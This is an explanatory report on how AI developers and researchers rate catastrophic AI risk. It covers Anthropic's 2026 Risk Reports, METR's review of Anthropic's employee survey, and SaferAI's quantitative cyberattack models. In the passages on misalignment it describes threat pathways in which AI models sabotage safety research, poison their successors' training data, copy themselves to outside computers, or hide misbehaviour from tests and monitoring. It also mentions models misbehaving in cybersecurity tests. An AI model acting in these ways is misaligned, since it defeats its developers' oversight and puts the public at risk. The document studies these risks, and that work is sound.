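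One threshold concerns AI that automates research. A model reaches it when automation doubles the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI contributed. Anthropic regards this as a possible early warning. The outcome it fears most is an effective scale-up of AI development by a factor of between 1,000 and 10 billion within a year, as quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the August report.

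METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this part of the August report with extensive access to Anthropic's unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the same models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both judgements can be true because doubling the pace of research falls far short of causing a catastrophe.

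A developer can also change a threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic then reported that its models may give such attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The revision may well be an improvement, but it changed what "threshold not met" means between February and August.

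### The ratings in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic announced the Risk Reports in February 2026 as documents that "quantify risk" across its deployed models. The overall ratings are nevertheless in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, the first under the new policy, rates four threats:

- **Sabotage:** an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.
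- **Automated research:** AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power or, if the AI has dangerous goals, causes catastrophic harm itself.
- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to obtain them.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons:** better-resourced groups use AI to create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

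Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the same four threats but renames the first "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment here roughly means that a model's internal processing conflicts with ethics, the law or its developer's intentions.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
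| Known weapons | Very low but not negligible | February's rating corrected to low |
| Novel weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty | No change reported |

Anthropic raised its risk rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its biological filters had been off for some contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. It didn't know about the problem when it gave the February rating, which had not considered those platforms. Its staff later found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations they reviewed, but Anthropic now considers other undiscovered failures more likely. The one-step change doesn't show whether the company thinks the risk was twice or 100 times as high as it first stated.

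Mowshowitz, who went through the August report claim by claim, did not think that "very low", "low" and "medium" had any strict definition, and called the conclusion "kind of vibey". Anthropic's own usage varies. In February, its summary table rated automated research "very low", but the text directly below called the risks "low" for all four threats, as did the chapter on automated research for its own topic. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) accordingly says that automated research "stays" at low, although the rating in the summary table had risen from "very low" to "low".

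Anthropic also sets an unusually high bar for "catastrophic" risk, using the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It says that it doesn't use the definition in California's SB 53, which starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, and that it addresses that law in separate documents. Readers who assume the Californian definition could be falsely reassured by a "low" rating, because the risk of an attack that kills 100 people could be much higher than the risk of global destabilisation.

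Anthropic did use a number to explain why it prioritizes sabotage. It focuses on sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more of its existing value. The expected harm from such sabotage would then be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. But the calculation doesn't specify the existing likelihood. A 50% increase would add half a percentage point if that likelihood is 1%, and five points if it is 10%.

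### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic assesses each risk in two ways. The *marginal* risk is what its models add to the risk from other developers' models. The *absolute* risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices.

Marginal risk can be much lower than total risk. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and the chance that someone uses one of them for a catastrophic attack is 2% per year. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the other four and the chance would hardly change. Each company could therefore truthfully call its marginal risk negligible, even though together they cause a 2% annual risk. A rating is hard to interpret if it doesn't specify which of the two it measures, so Anthropic's practice of addressing both is better than giving a single unexplained word.

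### From claims to a rating

In August Anthropic set out its reasoning on misalignment as a formula. It covers eight pathways to disaster, such as a model that poisons the training data of its successors or copies itself to outside computers. The company divides the risk from these pathways into three types of misalignment and breaks each one into three factors:

Risk = Σ (probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm not mitigated)

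Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think that it exists. It is "pervasive" if it shows up across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it arises only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. These are the values that Anthropic puts into the formula:

| Type of misalignment | Probability and harm | Would the harm be mitigated? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
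| Unknown and pervasive | Severe form is very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The formula is quantitative, but Anthropic gives its inputs in words. If "very unlikely" means 5% and mitigation works 60% of the time, there is a 2% chance of unknown, pervasive and uncontained misalignment. If "very unlikely" means 0.125%, the chance is 0.05%. These are the same as the yearly probabilities of the invented risks B and C. Both readings fit Anthropic's wording, and readers can't tell from the formula which one the company means.

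The factors also depend on each other. Much of the argument assumes that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deceive Anthropic's tests and monitoring. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false. If a model had these capabilities, hidden misalignment would be more likely and the harm would be harder to mitigate.

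Here is an invented example of the effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities.

| Strong covert capabilities? | Chance of hidden misalignment | Chance that mitigation fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (90%) | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Yes (10%) | 30% | 80% | 24% |

Weighting the last column gives a 2.5% chance of misalignment that nobody contains. Averaging each factor separately, to 3.9% and 17%, and then multiplying the averages gives only 0.7%, because this wrongly treats the two factors as independent. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the "somewhat likely" in the table. He argues that if pervasive misalignment existed and nobody had noticed it, Anthropic would probably not have mitigated it either.

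To complete its argument, Anthropic claims that its eight pathways are a sufficient list and that the risk from misalignment someone deliberately builds into a model is low. Mowshowitz disputes the first claim because ruling out eight scenarios doesn't rule out a ninth, which is much the same objection that critics made to the Reactor Safety Study. The second claim conflicts with Anthropic's statement that its arguments "likely still support" an overall rating of "very low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it can't be "very low" if the risk from deliberate misalignment is "low". If Anthropic had defined the range each rating covers, someone would probably have noticed the conflict before publication.

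### One word for level and confidence

Anthropic has published four ratings of this type of risk in less than a year:

| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |

Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4 described the risk as "very low". In April, Anthropic assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and judged that the risk had risen, but it kept the words "very low" and added a qualification. In August it replaced "very low" with a different term, while maintaining that its arguments probably still justified "very low". A reader who tracked only these terms would have missed the increase in April and might have misread the change in August.

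Anthropic attributed the August increase in its rating to recent disclosures of incidents in which AI models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. An incident can be evidence of a flaw in an argument, so The Next Web draws too sharp a distinction when it concludes that Anthropic raised the rating "to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence".

Suppose an argument supports a 0.1% chance of catastrophe but has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case the true figure is 3%. The overall probability is then 0.39%. If new incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 30%, the overall probability rises to 0.97%, even though the argument still supports 0.1%. Anthropic was therefore justified in raising its rating without finding a specific error in its reasoning.

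The word "low" doesn't show which of these things happened. Anthropic could also have used it after becoming certain that the models were somewhat more dangerous. A regulator would then want to ask for stronger safeguards, rather than the better evidence it would want in the present case. The accompanying text explains the reason this time, but a table of ratings would leave it out.

Anthropic has previously stated its confidence separately from the level of risk. In the pilot report, it gave a level of risk and then described itself as "moderately confident" in its conclusion. Its February rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", also gives both a level of risk and the uncertainty about it. The UK's National Risk Register and the IPCC likewise keep confidence separate from likelihood.

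The decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", according to a review that Anthropic had one of its own models write and published in the report. Mowshowitz was inclined to go further and call the risk "medium". Without definitions, nobody can tell how much of this disagreement is about the danger and how much is about what the words mean.

Even the direction of change is uncertain, because what Anthropic was rating also changed. The February definition of sabotage included innocent mistakes by AI models in high-stakes situations, but according to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February, while in August it mainly assessed the more capable Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2".

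### METR's review of the February report

A confident risk rating can rest on little evidence. In February, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating the research that Anthropic's own staff do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its automated tests had become so easy that they no longer revealed differences between models.

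METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey and the argument in March and April. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who all put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as 16 people who put it at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

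Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had been forecasting something easier or different, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic strongly pressured anyone, but noted that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and in the table with the key question it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

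METR doubted that the employees' judgements were reliable, because its own experiments with software developers had shown how badly people estimate the effect of AI on their work. It also pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically without fully automating research, for example by running every experiment while humans chose the direction. METR was therefore "uncertain" whether the lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

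METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic's estimate was probably right, but a reader could not have known that from Anthropic's evidence alone.

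METR published two versions of its review. The second took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response. It expected Anthropic to state that one survey respondent hadn't directly answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. These corrections make the description of the survey more accurate but leave the 50% cut-off unchanged. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it made no redactions.

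Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" but had less confidence in that rating than in earlier ones. The company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic added a numerical measure, a test based on past problems in its own research. Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of them, and the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. These percentages give some indication of how close a model is to a capability threshold, not of how likely a catastrophe is.

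### Numerical criteria and coloured zones

Elon Musk's company xAI set numerical limits for releasing a model in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a user pressures it.

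These criteria are easier to check than a rating of "low", because anyone with the same questions can repeat the test. But they measure how a model behaves on a test, so a 5% answer rate doesn't mean a 5% risk. An attacker can rephrase a question and try again. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one answer. The limit of 1 in 2 for dishonesty is even further from a risk estimate, because it isn't linked to a particular harm.

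In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework with three coloured zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and the red zone means suspending development or release. A "yellow line" is an early warning before the "red line", which marks an intolerable outcome.

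In principle, the framework comes closer to assessing risk than a capability threshold does, because it considers where a model will operate and who might cause harm with it, as well as what the model can do. Each colour also has a stated consequence, unlike the label "low". But the colours only rank models into three levels, so two yellow models may carry very different risks.

In a technical report the same month, the laboratory applied the zones to a range of recent models and found none in the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, and most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers gave a written judgement instead of a single colour. They said they could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and that firmer claims would need more detailed analysis.

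### Estimates under the EU Code

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI has signed its Safety and Security chapter, so Measure 3.4 applies to all four. The estimates they make under it go into reports to the AI Office. They have to publish summaries of these reports only as far as is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

The public documents may therefore differ from what the regulator receives. Anthropic said in February that its Risk Report may serve some regulatory requirements but isn't designed to cover them all, and that it would address the rest in separate documents. Those documents may give ranges or probabilities that the public report lacks, or they may describe the risks in the same words, which Measure 3.4 allows.

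## How is a numerical estimate of AI risk built?

A developer who wanted to send the regulator a probability distribution instead of the word "low" would need a procedure for producing one. SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management, published such a procedure in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

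1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Split each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world without AI.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI model can do, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how the factors change as the indicators rise.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to cyberattacks.

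### Scenarios and factors

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Existing lists of each give 560 combinations, but many are unrealistic. Hobbyists, for example, rarely attack well-guarded defence companies. The cyber study kept nine scenarios. Its team favoured attacks that are already common and left out those where they expected AI to make a negligible difference.

Each scenario has four factors, and their product is the expected damage per year:

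Expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 5 companies a year. Of these 500 attacks, 6% succeed, and each success costs the victim €1 million. That makes 30 successful attacks and €30 million in expected damage per year.

The chance of success is usually the hardest factor to judge, so analysts split it into steps. For cyberattacks they use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. They keep only the tactics that an attack can't succeed without. The chance of success is then a product of conditional probabilities:

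P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". In the example, 30% of attacks might get into the network, 50% of those might reach the important machines, and 40% of those might do the intended damage. The share of all attacks that do the intended damage would then be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%.

Unlike the multiplication for the two reactor pumps, this product doesn't assume that the steps are independent. But each expert has to estimate the chance of a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Someone who reports that 15% of *all* attacks reach the important machines has already counted the difficulty of getting in. Multiplying by 30% again would wrongly lower the estimated chance of success from 6% to 1.8%.

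When a step can be completed by more than one route, analysts combine the routes' probabilities using the gates of a fault tree. If a group can try both a deceptive email, which works 20% of the time, and a software flaw, which works 12.5% of the time, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 30%. This calculation assumes the two routes succeed or fail independently. If trying one route rules out the other, the chance depends on which one the group picks.

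Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows where a defence would help most. But the analyst must then name particular routes, and real attackers may take others. An expert who judges a larger step, such as "gets into the network", can allow for routes that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting when they have data on the result of a step but not on the ways to reach it.

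Murray and colleagues also considered measuring cost instead of probability, as Rodriguez and colleagues had done when they estimated how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive parts of an attack. They chose probability because it applies to more kinds of harm and is easier to combine, although they concede that cost may give a simpler measure of what AI adds.

### The baseline without AI

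The third step is to set a value for each factor, assuming attackers have no AI or only AI too weak to help them. The cyber study used roughly the previous two to three years of statistics published by police forces, government agencies and security companies. A specialist then reviewed each scenario.

The SaferAI team tested this kind of review by secretly changing 3 of the 12 probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

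The underlying data are poor. Companies often hide attacks to protect their reputation, and criminals don't publish their failures, so the share of attempts that succeed is especially uncertain. Jackson and colleagues add in their workshop paper that data on attacks without AI will become harder to find as attackers start using AI routinely. The last available baseline may then be one from before AI was in wide use, even though defences and criminal markets keep changing.

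### Benchmark scores as indicators

To estimate what AI adds, the experts need a measure of what an AI model can do. SaferAI uses *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive, and their results apply only to the model tested.

The cyber study uses two benchmarks with 40 tasks each. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and the time the fastest human team needed for each puzzle measures its difficulty. BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had an AI model rank the tasks and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the ranking.

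The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. They asked experts what value a factor would take if a given task were the hardest an AI model could solve. The answers form a table that converts benchmark scores into factor values. When a new model solves harder tasks, an analyst can look up the new values without asking the experts again.

The conversion assumes that every model solves the tasks in the same order, which isn't always true. It also assumes that the tasks resemble real attacks. Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, although some of the nine scenarios begin with a deceptive email. For such steps, Murray and colleagues assume that skill at hacking tasks gives some indication of skill at deception.

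### How experts estimate the effect of AI

The fifth step follows the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). For each factor and level of difficulty, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. Letting experts choose their own percentage is meant to reduce overconfidence. They first make their estimates alone, then discuss their reasons in an online workshop, then make a second and final set of estimates alone.

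Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine, who worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company in which criminals lock the company's files, steal copies and demand payment. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to give about 50 sets of estimates per round. One such scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

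For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to simulate experts. They wrote profiles of five imaginary specialists and prompted the model to answer as each one. The simulated experts gave only one round of estimates, because a second round had made little difference in earlier trials. A human specialist checked all the results for implausible values.

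### What each factor contributes

Suppose the experts in the invented example conclude that AI attracts some new groups, speeds up their work, doubles their success rate and lets them do slightly more damage.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 31% |
| Chance of success | 6% | 12% | 2 | 45% |
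| Damage per success | €1 million | €1.2 million | 1.2 | 12% |
| Expected damage per year | €30 million | €138 million | 4.6 | 100% |

No factor more than doubles, yet the expected damage rises 4.6 times.

The last column uses logarithms to divide the increase among the four factors. Changing one factor at a time would add €6 million, €18 million, €30 million and €6 million, or €60 million in total. Changing all four adds €108 million, because each factor also enlarges the effect of the others. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the factors' shares add up to 100%. The chance of success, for example, contributes ln 2 ÷ ln 4.608 = 45%. The cyber study uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. For factors that are multiplied together, this gives the same result as logarithms.

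The steps that make up the chance of success can be compared in the same way. If AI raises the three conditional probabilities from 30%, 50% and 40% to 40%, 60% and 50%, their product, the chance of success, doubles from 6% to 12%. The higher chance of getting into the network contributes most to this increase. A defence that halved that chance, from 40% to 20%, would also halve the expected damage, to €69 million.

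### From single values to ranges

The figure of €138 million hides how unsure the experts are. Suppose they give these ranges for the world with AI:

| Factor | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 200 | 130 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 12% | 26% | 13% |
| Damage per success | €0.8 million | €1.2 million | €2.8 million | €1.4 million |

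An analyst next fits a curve to each range to show which values within it are more likely. SaferAI uses a *beta distribution* for probabilities, since this type of curve stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as the number of attackers it uses a *PERT distribution*, which is a beta curve stretched between a lowest and a highest value. Its mean is:

Mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

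The example uses PERT curves for all four factors and treats the ends of the ranges as absolute limits. In SaferAI's method, the limits can lie beyond those ends, depending on how confident the expert was.

*Monte Carlo simulation* then combines the curves. A computer draws a random value for each factor, with likelier values drawn more often, and multiplies the four values. It repeats this thousands of times and records the results. In the example, the average result is €213 million per year. Half of the results are below about €190 million, and about 90% are between €80 million and €430 million.

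Multiplying the four lowest values would give €13 million, and the four highest €2.6 billion. The simulated range is much narrower because four independent factors almost never reach their extremes together. The average is well above €138 million because every range extends further above the best guess than below it. An analyst who multiplied only the best guesses would underestimate the expected damage by a third.

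These results describe uncertainty about the *average* yearly damage. About 18% of them exceed €300 million, but damage won't necessarily exceed that amount in 18% of years, because each year's total also depends on luck, such as whether a group happens to hit an unusually valuable target. The curve therefore differs from the exceedance curve that Kaplan and Garrick proposed, which would also require simulating individual attacks and the spread of losses among them. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because their ranges probably lead to an underestimate when rare attacks cause most of the damage.

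### The Bayesian network

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a set of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. In the SaferAI version, arrows lead from the benchmark scores to the factors. When an analyst enters a higher score, the factors linked to that benchmark change together. This reflects the fact that a more capable AI model helps at several stages of an attack, which is one important reason the factors rise and fall together.

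The network also leaves out other connections, such as an arrow between the chance of success and the number of attackers, though a higher chance would probably attract more of them. If the doubled success rate in the example drew in another 80 groups, the expected damage would be €230 million instead of €138 million. Adding every such connection soon becomes impractical. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that 5 factors form 10 pairs and 10 factors form 45, and someone would have to estimate how strongly each pair is related.

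Each expert's estimates for different factors are also correlated, since a person who expects AI to help with one factor may expect it to help with all of them. The simulation preserves this correlation by taking all the factors in a draw from the same expert. If one expert thinks AI multiplies each of the four factors by 1.1, and another thinks it multiplies each by 2, their combined multipliers are about 1.5 and 16, which average 8.7. Averaging their answers for each factor first would give 1.55 per factor and a combined multiplier of only 5.8, and would hide how much the experts disagree.

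### Results of the cyber study

The study compares the baseline with two levels of AI, one that matches the best scores available to the researchers in October 2025 and one that solves every task in both benchmarks. It grades attackers from 1, for hobbyists, to 5, for the top operations of the most capable states.

| Attack | Attacker grade | Risk with AI of October 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
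| Email fraud | 1 | Higher (largest increase) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | 2 | Higher |
| Overloading a company's systems | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, small company | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large company | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
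| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

The risk was higher with AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers had chosen scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so this doesn't mean that AI makes seven in nine types of cyberattack worse. The largest increase was for email fraud, where the link between the benchmarks and the attack is among the weakest.

The simulated experts explained the two decreases by arguing that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For example, a best guess of 5 attempts with a range of 3 to 19 has a mean of 7, while the same guess with a range of 3 to 7 has a mean of 5, which is 29% lower. The lower risk for espionage may therefore come partly from how the simulated experts set their ranges.

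The main cause of the increases varied by scenario. In some, AI mostly brought in more attackers, and in others it mostly raised their chance of success or the damage they did. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. The researchers also paired small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers move up to bigger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, and mixed results for infrastructure.

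### Human and simulated experts

Both groups made estimates for the ransomware attack on a small company, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%.

Such gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If three factors are each half as large, their product is one eighth as large. At the largest gap, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times that of the simulated experts. If the simulated experts were equally cautious in the other eight scenarios, the human experts would have estimated larger increases there too.

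The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same AI model with different instructions. They sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks, although the question stated that it could solve all the easier ones too. Human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is sensible for abilities that nobody has seen yet, but the simulated experts did not.

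The humans also made mistakes. One gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison shows how far the two groups differ but not which is closer to the truth.

Murray and colleagues warn readers not to base decisions on the exact figures yet, but they consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risk to tackle first. Comparisons are safer than absolute figures if the errors affect every scenario equally, but the ransomware results suggest that they don't. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans' but much lower quantities. Their estimates would therefore tend to understate the risk from a scenario in which AI mainly increases the number of attackers, relative to one in which it mainly raises the chance of success.

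Two simplifications may also raise the totals. The study assumes that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, as if the developer had no safeguards. It also leaves out new defences that companies might adopt in response. A developer could add the safeguards as a fifth factor. If they stopped half of all attackers from getting the AI's help, and those attackers carried on without it, the expected damage in the invented example would be €84 million, the average of €30 million and €138 million.

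### How quickly the benchmark scores go out of date

The benchmark scores used for the October 2025 results were already rising quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved about 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55% or 60% by October 2025 (the study gives both figures). On BountyBench, the best score rose from 5% to 12.5% during 2025.

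The study's "state of the art" stops at October 2025. OpenAI's later caution over releasing Astra suggests that this level understates what newer models could do for an attacker. The main advantage of linking the factors to benchmarks is that an analyst can enter newer scores and read off higher values. But this stops working once models solve every task, because the benchmarks no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. The experts would then have to start again with harder tasks.

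### Bayesian networks for thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also uses Bayesian networks, but to estimate how likely it is that a risk has crossed a limit set in advance. The final variable in the network has states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and the output is a probability for each state.

In a small invented network, for example, whether an employee opens a malicious email depends on how convincing AI can make the email and how good the company's filter is. There is a 40% chance that AI writes at an expert's level, and half of all companies have a strong filter.

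| AI-written emails | Filter | Chance that the employee opens the email |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Strong | 5% |
| Expert | Weak | 40% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 1% |
| Ordinary | Weak | 10% |

Weighting the four rows by their probabilities gives an overall chance of 12.3%. If a new test shows that AI writes at expert level, the analyst sets the probability of that to 100%, and the overall chance rises to 22.5%.

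The calculation also works backwards, from an outcome to its likely causes. If an employee has opened a malicious email, the chance that AI writes at expert level rises from 40% to 73%, and the chance that the company has a weak filter rises from 50% to 89%. Investigators could use this to decide what to check first. The SaferAI network is too simple for most questions of this kind, because it was designed to calculate only the overall chance of a successful attack.

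Jackson and colleagues include defences as separate variables, like the filter here. An analyst can then ask which defence would reduce the risk most, or what would happen if attackers and defenders improved together. Jackson and colleagues also propose weighting each expert's opinion as if it came from a certain number of observations, so that real data can gradually outweigh it.

They haven't produced a finished estimate. Their example, a diagram of email fraud that ends with an employee opening a message or not, is only an illustration. They also collected evidence that such a network could use. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in emails that an automated AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary fraudulent emails. In the same research, an AI model detected 97.25% of fraudulent emails with no false alarms. But they found no standard method for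 converting such results into probabilities for a network. Click rates in a company with filters and trained staff can differ from those in an experiment.

Larger networks also need far more numbers. A variable that depends on two others with two states each needs four rows, as above, while one that depends on ten such variables needs 1,024. Standard networks can't contain loops, according to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, so an analyst can't draw an arrow from attackers to defenders and another back, although each side reacts to the other.

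The two methods produce different things:

| | Murray and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much damage does a type of attack cause per year, with and without AI? | How likely is it that a risk has crossed a limit? |
| Output | A distribution of expected yearly damage in dollars | A probability for each level of risk |
| Defences | Stay the same | Can change |
| Worked out so far | Nine cyberattack scenarios | One illustrative diagram |

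A regulator using a 5% probability of "intolerable" risk would also need to define "intolerable", which is a vague word. The SaferAI method could supply a definition in terms of expected damage, though someone would still have to choose the threshold. If "intolerable" meant an expected damage above €300 million per year, the simulation in the invented example would put its probability at about 18%.

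### Harms without a comparable model

The EU Code of Practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Murray and colleagues designed their method for all four but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that the other three have no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, so each team of analysts has to invent its own list of steps. Two teams could then disagree about a risk because they had divided it into different steps.

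Biological attacks come closest to having a comparable model, because they have an attacker, a series of steps and a measurable harm. Righetti has published estimates of how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI helped more people make a dangerous virus. The baseline rate of attacks is hard to estimate because there have been so few.

Loss of control has no baseline rate without AI, so an analyst can't start from a known rate and estimate how much AI increases it. The same problem affects any attack that AI makes possible for the first time. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs sabotaging a uranium-processing plant. If nobody attempts this today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero, so the experts would have to guess the number of attackers directly.

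Analysts would have to agree on a unit of damage for manipulation before they could estimate the damage per success, because a shift in public opinion doesn't have a cost in euros as a fraud does.

SaferAI does not claim that its method works for bias, job losses or other harms that build up gradually. Such harms don't involve a single attack that can be divided into steps. Some of them, such as a slow erosion of fundamental rights, could still count as systemic risks under EU law.

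## How far can numbers be trusted for events without precedent?

Murray and colleagues warned readers not to act on the exact figures from their cyberattack models, even though criminals attack companies every day and police forces publish statistics on these attacks. Analysts have far less data for an engineered epidemic or an AI model that escapes its developer's control. Some critics doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the probability of such events, and the forecasts that can be checked so far partly support them.

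### What a probability can rest on

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against such numbers, mainly estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement.

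Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, known as a *reference class*. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%. Proposed reference classes for extinction by AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of them contains a case of anyone building a superintelligent AI or losing control of it.

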